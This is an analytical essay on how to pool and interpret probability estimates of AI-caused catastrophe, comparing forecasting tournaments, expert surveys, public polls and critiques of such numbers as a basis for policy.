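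When politicians mention a percentage, they are often talking about how much risk is acceptable. Common Dreams quotes William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for Congress in 2026, as saying that he "can't see the future" but that even a 5% chance of disasters such as "a rogue AI hacker taking down the economy" would be too great. He was rejecting that level of risk, not estimating it, so an organiser who entered 5% into a linear pool would misread him.

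It is much harder to show that fairness is a reason to count the probability estimates of those who bear the risk. Airline passengers may have a claim to decide how much danger from a storm they will accept, and whether to take off. But if the pilot averaged their guesses into the weather forecast, they would have to make that decision with a worse forecast.

Even unanimous agreement does not carry the same weight for probabilities as it does for votes. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, by the philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin (2015), shows this with an urn in which 2% of the balls are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer who has seen neither ball asks each of them for the probability that they drew an even number of white balls between them, counting zero as even.

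Both have drawn white. Each assumes that the other probably drew black, and so answers 2%. Every linear pool of their answers is also 2%. But the observer can work out that a person would say 2% only after drawing a white ball. There must have been two white balls, so the right probability is 100%. A probability can be badly wrong even if everybody shares it, whereas a candidate wins if everybody votes for them. Mongin notes that the two people would correct themselves if they heard each other's answers.

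### Dread, control and consent

The psychologist Paul Slovic would resist leaving risk assessment to experts, because his research suggests that lay people and experts mean different things by "risk". Experts mostly count expected deaths, while lay people also find a risk less acceptable if it is dreaded, potentially catastrophic, unfairly distributed, involuntary, uncontrollable, new, or a burden on future generations. Slovic calls this a "rival rationality" that deserves respect. Extinction caused by AI would score high on nearly all of these criteria.

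In *The Laws of Fear*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2001) doubts that these qualities explain people's fears. Slovic's team supplied the qualities and had people rate each hazard on them, using a seven-point scale. Someone who wrongly believed that pesticides kill huge numbers of people might have rated pesticides badly on everything else too. Of ninety hazards, people ranked smoking ninth and marijuana 85th, and it is hard to see how consent or fairness could explain that gap.

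Sunstein thinks simple mistakes explain much of the public's disagreement with experts. People overestimate deaths from tornadoes and homicide, which make the news, and underestimate deaths from strokes and diabetes. They may also notice a danger but overlook the drawbacks of removing it. Parents in New York wanted asbestos removed from the schools, although experts thought the risk was small. They changed their minds when the work closed the schools for weeks. Sunstein concludes that governments should respond "to people's values, not to their errors".

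This is a good reply about asbestos, because scientists have evidence of how many people it kills. It is less convincing about AI. There are no deaths from extinction to count, and the expert groups disagree by a factor of eight, so a government that tried to follow the facts would have to rely on somebody's opinion.

But Slovic's findings don't show that the public's probabilities should count either. Dread and lack of consent are reasons to tolerate less of a risk, but they aren't evidence that the disaster is more likely. Sunstein mentions a federal analysis of arsenic regulation that added 7% to the monetary value of the risk because exposure to arsenic is involuntary and hard to control. This accounted for consent without requiring the analysts to raise their estimate of how much cancer arsenic causes.

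If an organiser mixes people's beliefs with their values, dread can count twice. Suppose a woman believes the chance of catastrophe is 2%. She would tolerate a 10% chance if she thought only about deaths, but because she dreads this kind of disaster, she will tolerate only 5%. By her own beliefs and values, development can continue, since 2% is below 5%. But if dread also leads her to tell a pollster 6%, and a government compares that figure with her 5% threshold, it will stop development on her behalf, against her judgement.

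### Who chooses the experts?

Supporters of the democratic argument have a strong reply to anyone who would leave the probability to experts. Choosing the experts is itself a political act in a contested case like this one. Suppose voters decided that AI development should stop if the probability of extinction by 2100 was above 1%. The XPT's AI experts gave a median of 3% and its superforecasters gave 0.38%, so a government would stop development if it relied on the experts and continue if it relied on the superforecasters. Whoever picks the panel in effect makes the decision, and people can reasonably disagree about which panel to trust.

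The choice of outcome matters in the same way. In *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* (1999), Slovic writes that "whoever controls the definition of risk controls the rational solution". The same AI experts put the probability of catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, four times their figure for extinction. A government with a 5% threshold could continue or stop depending on which outcome it asked about, even though the experts' beliefs would be the same.

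Citizens also have good reason not to adopt a panel's figure as their own. Hansson remarks that, for people who aren't experts, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk. Say a panel puts the probability of extinction at 0.1%, and a citizen thinks there is a 5% chance that the panel has misunderstood the problem, in which case the probability would be 10%. The citizen's own probability should then be

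0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10% ≈ 0.6%

The citizen is rational to hold this estimate, which is six times the panel's. More than four-fifths of it comes from the possibility that the panel is wrong.

The point about choosing experts is right, but it supports giving the public power over appointments rather than weight in the pool. An elected legislature could define the outcome and deadline to be forecast, and choose the panel, before anyone gives a probability. Or it could ask a random sample of citizens to question rival experts, much as Landemore proposes for lawmaking in *Open Democracy* (2020). Thomas Christiano similarly argues that citizens should choose society's aims and leave most questions about means to specialists.

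When people can't agree on who the experts are, a government can publish each group's estimate separately and let voters see which exceed the threshold. This is simpler than giving everyone equal weight, which some might call the only fair fallback.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

Beliefs and values may need to be kept apart even when people agree on what to do, because they can reach the same preference for conflicting reasons. Mongin calls such agreement "spurious unanimity". He raises it as an objection to the Pareto principle, a common assumption in economics that society should prefer one option to another if all its members do. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident.

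Mongin's own example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich, fast-growing neighbour. Some people in the poor country expect the bridge to end their old way of life, and want it to. The rest expect it to add a little convenience and leave the old way of life intact, which is what they want. All of them favour the bridge, but Mongin argues that an international organisation shouldn't treat their agreement as a reason to build it.

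The same thing can happen with a pause in AI development. Imagine that Nadia thinks AI will probably surpass human abilities, and that this would be dangerous, although weaker AI would be very useful. Tom thinks AI will probably never surpass people and that the industry is wasting money and electricity, although he would be delighted if it succeeded. The table shows how good each of them thinks it would be to continue, with a pause counting as zero:

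| | Nadia | Tom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that AI surpasses people | 80% | 10% | 45% |
| Value of continuing if it does | −4 | +10 | +3 |
| Value of continuing if it does not | +6 | −2 | +2 |
| Expected value of continuing | −2.0 | −0.8 | +2.45 |

Nadia's expected value is 0.8 × (−4) + 0.2 × 6 = −2.0, and Tom's is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8, so both support the pause. But an observer who averages their probabilities and their values separately gets +2.45, which favours continuing.

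Averaging their values assumes that one point means the same to both of them, which is debatable. The problem remains without that assumption, since Nadia and Tom both support the pause only because their probabilities differ. If both adopted the average probability of 45% and kept their own values, continuing would be worth +1.5 to Nadia and +3.4 to Tom, and both would oppose the pause. If Tom accepted Nadia's 80%, continuing would be worth +7.6 to him, and he would strongly oppose the pause. If Nadia accepted Tom's 10%, continuing would be worth +5.0 to her, and she would oppose the pause.

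If a pollster records only that Tom and Nadia both voted for a pause, nobody can tell from the result that a breakthrough in AI might turn Tom against it, or that years of stagnation might turn Nadia against it. Nor can anyone tell how likely either of them thinks superhuman AI is.

Mongin also describes a theorem showing that the difficulty is general. Suppose an observer maximises expected utility, as the individuals do, and adopts every preference that they all share. Under certain technical conditions, either the observer's probabilities or values must match one person's. If the observer must also respect cases where some people are indifferent, no consistent set of preferences is possible.

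A vote for a pause can still be legitimate. Mongin distinguishes the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, the idea that political decisions are legitimate only if they originate with the people. Voters may elect a president for incompatible reasons, and the winner still takes office. Nadia and Tom's votes can decide whether to pause, but they are not evidence about how dangerous AI is.

### Polls on slowing or banning AI

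Many Americans would like AI to develop more slowly. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports on a September poll of 2,140 US adults by AP-NORC, in which 64% thought so and 8% thought development was too slow. Support for stronger measures depends heavily on the alternative. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) describes a June survey of 1,007 likely voters that made them choose between pairs of policies:

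| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

Support for a ban was three times as high when the alternative was no regulation as when it was mandatory standards. The voters' answers fit a sensible ranking, with standards first, a ban second and no regulation last. A preference is always relative to some alternative, but a voter's estimate of the probability of extinction should not change because a pollster mentions a different policy.

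The survey has weaknesses even as a guide to preferences. Its respondents came from opt-in web panels, and its description of the standards mentioned preventing bioweapons, which probably made the standards more attractive.

In September the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had set rules, and permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. Among Republicans, 63% supported it. Yet CBS News found the same month that Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it. The results don't necessarily conflict, since Data for Progress asked about a single proposal, and voters who prefer a pause to nothing may prefer regulation to a pause.

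An organiser can't convert that 68% into a probability. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% and tolerates 1% will support the bill, and so will someone who puts it at 40% and tolerates 10%. Others may support it for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise protecting American workers, roughly as many as wanted it to keep AI under human control.

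The same is true of the widest agreement in these polls. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 86% of voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. A voter could consistently agree with both whether she thought the chance of losing control was 1% or 90%.

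## The case against pooling anyone's estimate

Adding people to a pool makes its estimate more accurate only if they know something about the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody knows enough about extinction by AI to give a useful probability.

They object to using such forecasts in government policy, but not to making them as an academic exercise, and they accept that companies may find them helpful. A government that limits people's freedom has to explain why, and a number alone is not an explanation. If two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, anyone would ask to see the evidence.

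### Three ways to justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to convince a sceptic that a probability is right: infer it from past cases, derive it from a model, or ask the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. For the risk of extinction by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether people can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

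Smaller AI disasters might make a better reference class. Harford notes that the Automatic AI Risks Outlook also forecasts disasters that kill as few as a thousand people, which people can observe and perhaps learn from. But the blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI has killed too few people to establish a trend. Any trend would also describe today's systems, but the worry is about future ones.

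Models can estimate the risk from asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests also help them work out how big an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide. Some researchers have tried to model AI by assuming that human-level systems will need about as much computation as a brain. Even if that is right, it only helps to predict when such systems will arrive, not whether people will lose control of them.

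That leaves judgement, and forecasters' judgements differ widely. In the XPT, the middle half of the AI experts' answers on extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while a quarter of the superforecasters answered close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the answers rested on the sort of speculation anyone might engage in, with no quantitative models behind them. One idea was that an AI system might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

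A forecaster with a good record can still ask to be trusted. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that skill at forecasting elections would not make someone believable about aliens, and that ordinary records can't show who exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about, and those probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. If they answer different sets of questions, it takes about a trillion forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score.

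They go too far in concluding that nobody could detect such exaggeration. Most of the trillion questions are needed because the two forecasters answer different ones, and luck in which questions each gets has to average out. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough. An organiser could also ask mainly about rare events. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and is right, the chance that none of them happens is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so 300 non-events would be good evidence that she exaggerates. But the questions would have to be about things like dam failures and plane crashes, and a sceptic could still say that extinction by AI resembles none of them.

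### Authority without evidence

Researchers pool estimates partly in the hope that errors will cancel. Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason to expect this, because most forecasters may share the same biases. They discuss only biases that would make the estimates too high, because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. That principle is reasonable for a legislature, but it doesn't help someone who wants the most accurate estimate.

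Critics of pooling also warn that forecasters can come to agree without learning anything. The XPT has published its medians. If a future tournament gave prizes for predicting other participants' answers, participants could start from those medians and adjust them slightly. Their answers would be closer together and the pool would look more reliable, even though nobody had new evidence about AI.

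The public may also mistake the number for a measurement. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, observes that most of the probabilities people come across, such as rain forecasts and surgery odds, come from a well-understood procedure. A client would be angry if a financial adviser put the chance of ruin at 0.05% and later admitted to guessing. Valentine is writing about individual experts, but a figure based on thousands of researchers sounds even more like the result of such a procedure. Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should ignore surveys that simply report researchers' aggregate numbers. They are less critical of the XPT, which published its participants' reasoning.

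The argument came back in September 2026, after Hubinger's warning. Gold objected to such numbers on 14 September. Two days later, Shendruk quoted Narayanan and Kapoor's essay and added that rerunning the 2022 tournament would only produce "a fresher hunch". Narayanan and Kapoor did not respond directly to the 10% figure, according to The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026).

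### What worries AI researchers most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) surveyed AI researchers without asking for probabilities (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). They collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers to an online repository since 2020, then emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The reported response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started the survey. About 5.3% finished it, and the team analysed 4,260 responses.

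One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories, and could put an answer into as many as three. These are the four most common worries and four that bear on catastrophe:

| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
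| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Superintelligent or sentient AI | 2.0% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

About 126 people therefore named existential risk, a share that O'Donovan and colleagues round to 3% and offer as a corrective to the attention the risk gets. The figure depends on how they drew the categories. Adding "alignment and control" and "disempowerment" would raise it to 8.4%, or somewhat less if some answers were in more than one category. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI.

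O'Donovan and colleagues object that surveys like ESPAI treat researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and "mask the uncertainty and diversity that normally characterises scientific research". A researcher who thinks the real danger is a few companies gaining too much power cannot say so when the question asks for the probability of extinction.

This is a good objection to publishing a single average. It is weaker against probability surveys in general, because the full range of answers shows how much people disagree. The UCL question also leaves out information, since it doesn't record how sure anyone is. O'Donovan and colleagues think their results support the idea that the people closest to a technology are the most uncertain about it. But a long list of worries can't show that, because a hundred researchers could each be certain about a different danger.

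### How 3% fits with 5%

The UCL survey's 3% and ESPAI's median of 5% can both be right, because the first is a share of people and the second is a probability.

Suppose every researcher thinks there is a 90% chance that AI will spread harmful misinformation and a 5% chance that it will cause extinction. If they all name the more likely harm as their biggest worry, none of them names extinction. If they instead multiply each probability by how bad the outcome would be, they all name extinction, provided they consider it more than 18 times as bad as misinformation. So the share who name extinction could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, even though every researcher gives it a 5% chance. Similarly, few homeowners would name fire as their biggest worry about the house, but most insure against it.

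The UCL survey may still be evidence of how firmly researchers hold such credences. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and it would be odd to believe that firmly and worry more about hype, which 5.1% of respondents named. Perhaps many people who write 5% on a survey don't really believe it, or perhaps people worry most about harms they can already see. Some respondents may have thought the danger too remote, since 5% of those who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. The answers are also more than two years old.

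### Decisions imply probabilities

Some replies to Narayanan and Kapoor miss their point. Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accused them of misunderstanding Bayesian epistemology, the theory that treats probabilities as degrees of belief. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, and object only that these particular probabilities are unreliable. Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, argued in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that stated probabilities make it possible to track who predicts AI progress accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor agree, but doubt that a good record on AI progress is much evidence of accuracy about extinction.

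A harder objection to answer is that every decision implies a probability, whether or not anyone states it. Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute without knowing how worried to be. He reasoned that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That calculation requires the probability to be at least 0.1% already.

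In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor propose instead that governments prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Their suggestions include early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, which a government can adopt without a probability of extinction. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still want a broad range of defences, with most emphasis on society's ability to recover from shocks.

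But some of their recommendations are safe only on certain assumptions. They advise governments to pursue, cautiously and for now, policies such as encouraging companies to release open models, while admitting that such policies could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Like continuing AI development, such a policy is worthwhile on average only if the chance of uncontrollable AI is below some threshold. If the loss when AI proves uncontrollable would be 999 times the gain when it stays manageable, that threshold is 0.1%. Someone who thinks the chance is higher should reject the policy. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, disputes several of the beliefs that make the danger look small, including the belief that advanced AI will spread slowly.

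Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote in 2024 that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A commenter on their essay asked how they could know this if forecasts of the risk are so unreliable. They could answer that comparing the risks of two policies is easier than estimating either one, and it often is. But the comparison depends on judgements about how AI might escape control, and there is no better reference class for those judgements than for the forecasts.

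So governments have to rely on somebody's probability. That isn't a reason to use a survey average, because needing a number doesn't make a baseless one accurate. Governments also still have to justify their policies, and a company that loses its business to a ban can fairly ask for a better reason than the median of some guesses.

### If nobody published an average

Individual estimates reach the news even if nobody pools them. Lambert (2026) observes in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* that what reached the public that September was "some of the most extreme views of risk". Without surveys and tournaments, readers would have had only figures like Hubinger's and Huang's.

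That is a good reason to ask many people, but not necessarily to average their probabilities. The UCL team also put the views of a few outspoken people in context without collecting any probabilities. A journalist could provide similar context by printing the range of the XPT's answers.

An average may also distract from more useful questions. Harford retells a story about a maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power. They never seriously considered whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles, so even a perfect forecast would not have helped them. A government that knew the risk of extinction was exactly 5% would still have to find out which safeguards would reduce it.

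### Reporting opinion and estimating risk

Someone who publishes an average can avoid most of Narayanan and Kapoor's objections by presenting it only as a summary of opinion. "The median AI researcher puts the risk at 5%" can be true even if the risk is really 0.01% or 50%.

For a mean, the difference is easy to write down. If n people from some population answer a survey, their average is

p̄ = θ + b + e

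Here θ is the probability that the evidence best supports, b is the average error of the whole population, and e is the chance error from surveying only some of its members. In a random sample, e shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so a large enough sample gives a good estimate of θ + b, the population's average belief. That is enough for an organiser who wants to report opinion. But one who wants to estimate the risk needs θ, and b is then an error of unknown size that stays the same however many people answer. Narayanan and Kapoor might add that the evidence about AI is too thin to determine θ.

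A report of opinion needs no reference class, model of AI or forecasting record. It can also meet the UCL team's objection if it gives the whole spread of answers rather than one number. Karanam likewise treats the UCL answers as evidence of how researchers see the risks, not as predictions.

But readers will often mistake a report of opinion for an estimate of the risk, as Valentine's example of the financial adviser suggests. Treating a pool as a report of opinion also gives no support to most of the weighting schemes that people propose. The average answer of AI researchers or of superforecasters describes that group's opinion, but a pool that gives each group half the weight describes no actual population. Anyone who publishes such a pool is estimating the risk, and so has to answer Narayanan and Kapoor by explaining what the two groups know about it.

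## How much of the result the choice of population settles

The published median estimates of the risk are 0.38% among superforecasters, 5% among AI researchers and 25% among attendees of the Summit on Existential Security. These figures can't show how much the choice of population matters by itself, because the groups answered questions with different outcomes, deadlines and causes. That requires comparing groups that answered the same question.

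### Three groups in one tournament

The XPT allows such a comparison, because all its participants answered the same questions under the same rules. For extinction caused by AI by 2100, the medians were 0.38% for superforecasters, 3% for AI experts and 4.75% for general existential-risk experts. As a rough illustration, suppose an organiser treats each median as one credence and puts the three into a linear pool:

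| Weighting | Superforecasters | AI experts | Existential-risk experts | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly superforecasters | 80% | 10% | 10% | 1.1% |
| By number of participants | 67% | 22% | 11% | 1.5% |
| Equal groups | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 2.7% |
| Mostly AI experts | 10% | 80% | 10% | 2.9% |
| Mostly existential-risk experts | 10% | 10% | 80% | 4.1% |

The pooled estimate almost quadruples between the first row and the last. Weighting by number of participants gives a low result because superforecasters outnumbered the other two groups by two to one.

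This average of medians is only an illustration, because it is neither the mean nor the median of everyone's answers. A linear pool would use each group's mean, and group means usually differ by a smaller factor than group medians.

The pooled estimate depends on chance as well as weighting. The tournament had only fifteen existential-risk experts, so the 95% confidence interval for their median is wide, from 1.9% to 14%. If they get 80% of the weight, the pool could be anywhere from 1.9% to 11.5%, depending on where in that interval their median falls, which is a wider range than the one in the table. The interval also includes the AI experts' 3%, so the only clear division in the tournament is between superforecasters and the two expert groups.

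The gap between AI experts and superforecasters depends on the deadline. The AI experts' median probability of extinction was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and eight times for 2100. In percentage points, though, the gap grew from 0.02 to about 1.1 and then 2.6. A government that acts only on risks above 1% would not act on either group's estimate for 2030. For 2050, it would act on the AI experts' 1.1% but not on the superforecasters' 0.03%.

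### Disagreement inside each group

Estimates varied far more within each group than the medians varied between groups. Among superforecasters, the highest estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. Apart from two much lower answers, the AI experts' estimates ranged from about one in a thousand to near certainty. The existential-risk experts' estimates were closer together but still differed by a factor of ten or more.

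The groups' estimates also overlapped. A quarter of the AI experts gave 0.25% or less, below the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. A reader who knows only that an estimate came from an AI expert therefore can't infer much about its size.

That matters most for lone estimates and small panels. The choice of population still matters, because a median can be stable even when individual answers vary enormously. Two groups of a thousand people each might both give answers from 0% to 90% and still have medians of 1% and 5% in every survey.

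The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar pattern in its LEAP panel's forecasts of AI's progress and effects. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variance in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Yet the institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. Replacing the panel's computer scientists with economists would probably have left the medians much the same, though opinions about catastrophe might differ more by profession.

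### A newer panel and a smaller disaster

LEAP began with 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Forecasters considered two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians:

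| Scenario | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid-progress scenario, the experts' median probability of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100 was 15%. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI in that scenario, and about 30% in the slow-progress one.

The experts' median estimate for 2100 is five times as high with rapid AI progress as with slow progress. In the 2022 XPT, the AI experts' median for a catastrophe of this kind by 2100 was 12%, 5.6 times the superforecasters' 2.13%. Changing the assumption about AI progress therefore changed the experts' median by about the same factor as switching between populations did in the XPT.

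To get a single number from the two scenarios, an organiser would need to know how likely each is and what to expect if progress falls between them. LEAP's question about the speed of progress doesn't supply that. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that LEAP asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030. A panellist could answer 30% either because they see a 30% chance that progress will be so fast that everyone chooses "rapid", or because they expect moderate progress and are sure that 30% of the panel will call it rapid.

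The institute's written summary gives only the experts' medians for the catastrophe question. It compares all three groups on a smaller disaster, an AI-driven event before the end of 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. The median was 70% among superforecasters, 62% among experts and 35% among the public.

The ranking is almost the reverse of the XPT's, where superforecasters gave the lowest median for extinction and the public's 2% was much closer to the experts'. The two results are easier to compare as odds, p / (1 − p) for a median of p, because ratios of probabilities shrink as the probabilities approach 100%. The superforecasters' odds were about a fifth of the public's for extinction, but more than four times the public's for the smaller disaster. These were different people in different years, but such a large reversal makes it hard to call any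 group simply more alarmed about AI.

One possible explanation is that superforecasters rely on how often similar things have happened, and no such record exists for extinction. Accidents that kill 50 people are common, and AI will be part of more and more of the systems that can cause them. The forecasters most often expected such a disaster to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

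Experts and superforecasters agreed on several other forecasts in the ninth wave. Both groups gave a 50% chance that the smaller disaster, if it happens at all, will happen by 2035, and a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. How an organiser weighted the two groups would make little difference to either pooled forecast.

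### The same people, different outcomes

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a 2023 adversarial collaboration in which the choice of population at first seems decisive. The final median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 0.12% among the eleven sceptics and 20% among the eleven worried participants. The highest sceptical estimate, 2%, was below the lowest worried one, 2.4%.

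But the organisers had chosen these people because they disagreed. Every sceptic had put extinction by AI below 1% in the XPT, and the organisers expected every worried participant to give more than 10%. The gap therefore can't show how far any two populations differ. The study is more useful for showing how the same 22 people responded to different questions:

| Outcome caused by AI | Sceptics | Worried group | Ratio |
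|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 |
| More than 60% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% | 32 |
| Any of a broader set of harms by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 4.6 |
| Any of the same broader set within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |

The broader set included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being below four on a ten-point scale. The ratio of the two groups' odds also falls, from about 208 in the first row to 1.6 in the last, so larger percentages alone don't explain why the ratio of their percentages shrinks.

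Much of the remaining disagreement was about timing. The worried group put most of its probability of harm before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs over the whole millennium. The organisers also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three of the eleven sceptics answering "never".

The definition of existential catastrophe also affected the result. It covered extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million or its economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. An AI system could permanently take control of the world without meeting that definition, as long as enough people survived and the economy kept running. Six worried participants lowered their estimates during the project, and one of them did so partly by moving probability from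 existential catastrophe to an AI takeover. That brought the two groups' estimates closer together, although this participant may have been as worried about AI as before.

The highest short-term figure in the debate comes with one of the loosest definitions. Scribner reported a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, a figure from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The researchers questioned 272 experts between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants give estimates, read each other's anonymous answers and reasons, and revise. The experts rated 24 kinds of risk, and 21.5% was their mean estimate for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design.

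In the Delphi study, "catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage, or the collapse of democratic norms. The XPT's threshold was about 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues first set the Delphi study's financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that every year.

LEAP's experts gave a 1% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, even with rapid progress. The Delphi figure is more than twenty times as high, probably in large part because of its looser definition. The populations also differ, since the Delphi participants were specialists in AI risk who rated only the kinds of risk they knew about. The Delphi figure is also a mean, while LEAP's is a median. Because the definitions, populations and statistics all differ, nobody can calculate how much of the gap comes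 from the choice of population.

The Delphi panel's estimate also fell from 21.5% to 12% when the experts assumed that governments and companies would take pragmatic, cost-effective measures against the risks of AI, rather than no additional measures. A reader comparing two conflicting estimates therefore needs to check whether they use the same outcome, deadline and assumptions before attributing the difference to the choice of population.

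### How many independent opinions a sample contains

Once an organiser has chosen a population, surveying more of its members improves the estimate less than surveying independent sources would, because the members' errors are correlated. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that dependent sources provide only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* (Jacobs, 1995) applied the same idea to experts' probability estimates.

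The formula for correlated forecasters follows in two steps. Suppose n people's errors average out to zero in the long run, each with variance σ², and the correlation between any two people's errors is r. The error of their average then has variance

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of k independent people would have an error variance of σ² / k. The two are equal when

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

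With a correlation of 0.1, where the ceiling is 1/r = 10, very large samples are worth little more than fairly small ones:

| Sample | People | Worth, if r = 0.1 | Worth, if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI survey of AI researchers, 2023 | 2,778 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| Delphi study | 272 | 9.7 | 3.3 |
| Superforecasters in the XPT | 88 | 9.1 | 3.2 |
| Summit on Existential Security | 59 | 8.7 | 3.2 |
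| Existential-risk experts in the XPT | 15 | 6.3 | 2.9 |

ESPAI had 47 times as many respondents as the summit survey, but if the correlation was 0.1 in both, it contained only about 15% more independent information. So when the aim is accuracy, two groups whose members are about equally accurate and equally correlated should get roughly equal weights, even if one has thousands of members and the other has dozens.

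Nobody knows the real correlation for forecasts of extinction, because measuring it would require questions of this kind with known answers. It could easily be higher than 0.1. INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, suggests that ten similar experts may provide as much information as two or three independent ones, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.26 to 0.44. It adds that experts who rely on the same sources will give similar answers, which can make an outcome look more certain than it is.

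The adversarial collaboration provides some direct evidence of shared influence. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how they would react if, by 2030, at least three of five named safety researchers had halved their estimates of existential catastrophe. The median worried participant would have lowered their estimate from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not have changed their estimates. Following people who know more can be reasonable, but if eleven participants would all follow the same five researchers, their estimates are far from independent.

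Adding a second population can therefore help more than enlarging the first. Suppose an organiser has very large samples from two equally accurate populations and gives each half the weight. If errors have a correlation of r within each population and s between them, the pool is worth

2 / (r + s)

independent people. With r = 0.1, that is twenty if the two populations' errors are unrelated, and about thirteen if s is 0.05. If s is also 0.1, the second population adds nothing, because its members make the same mistakes as the first.

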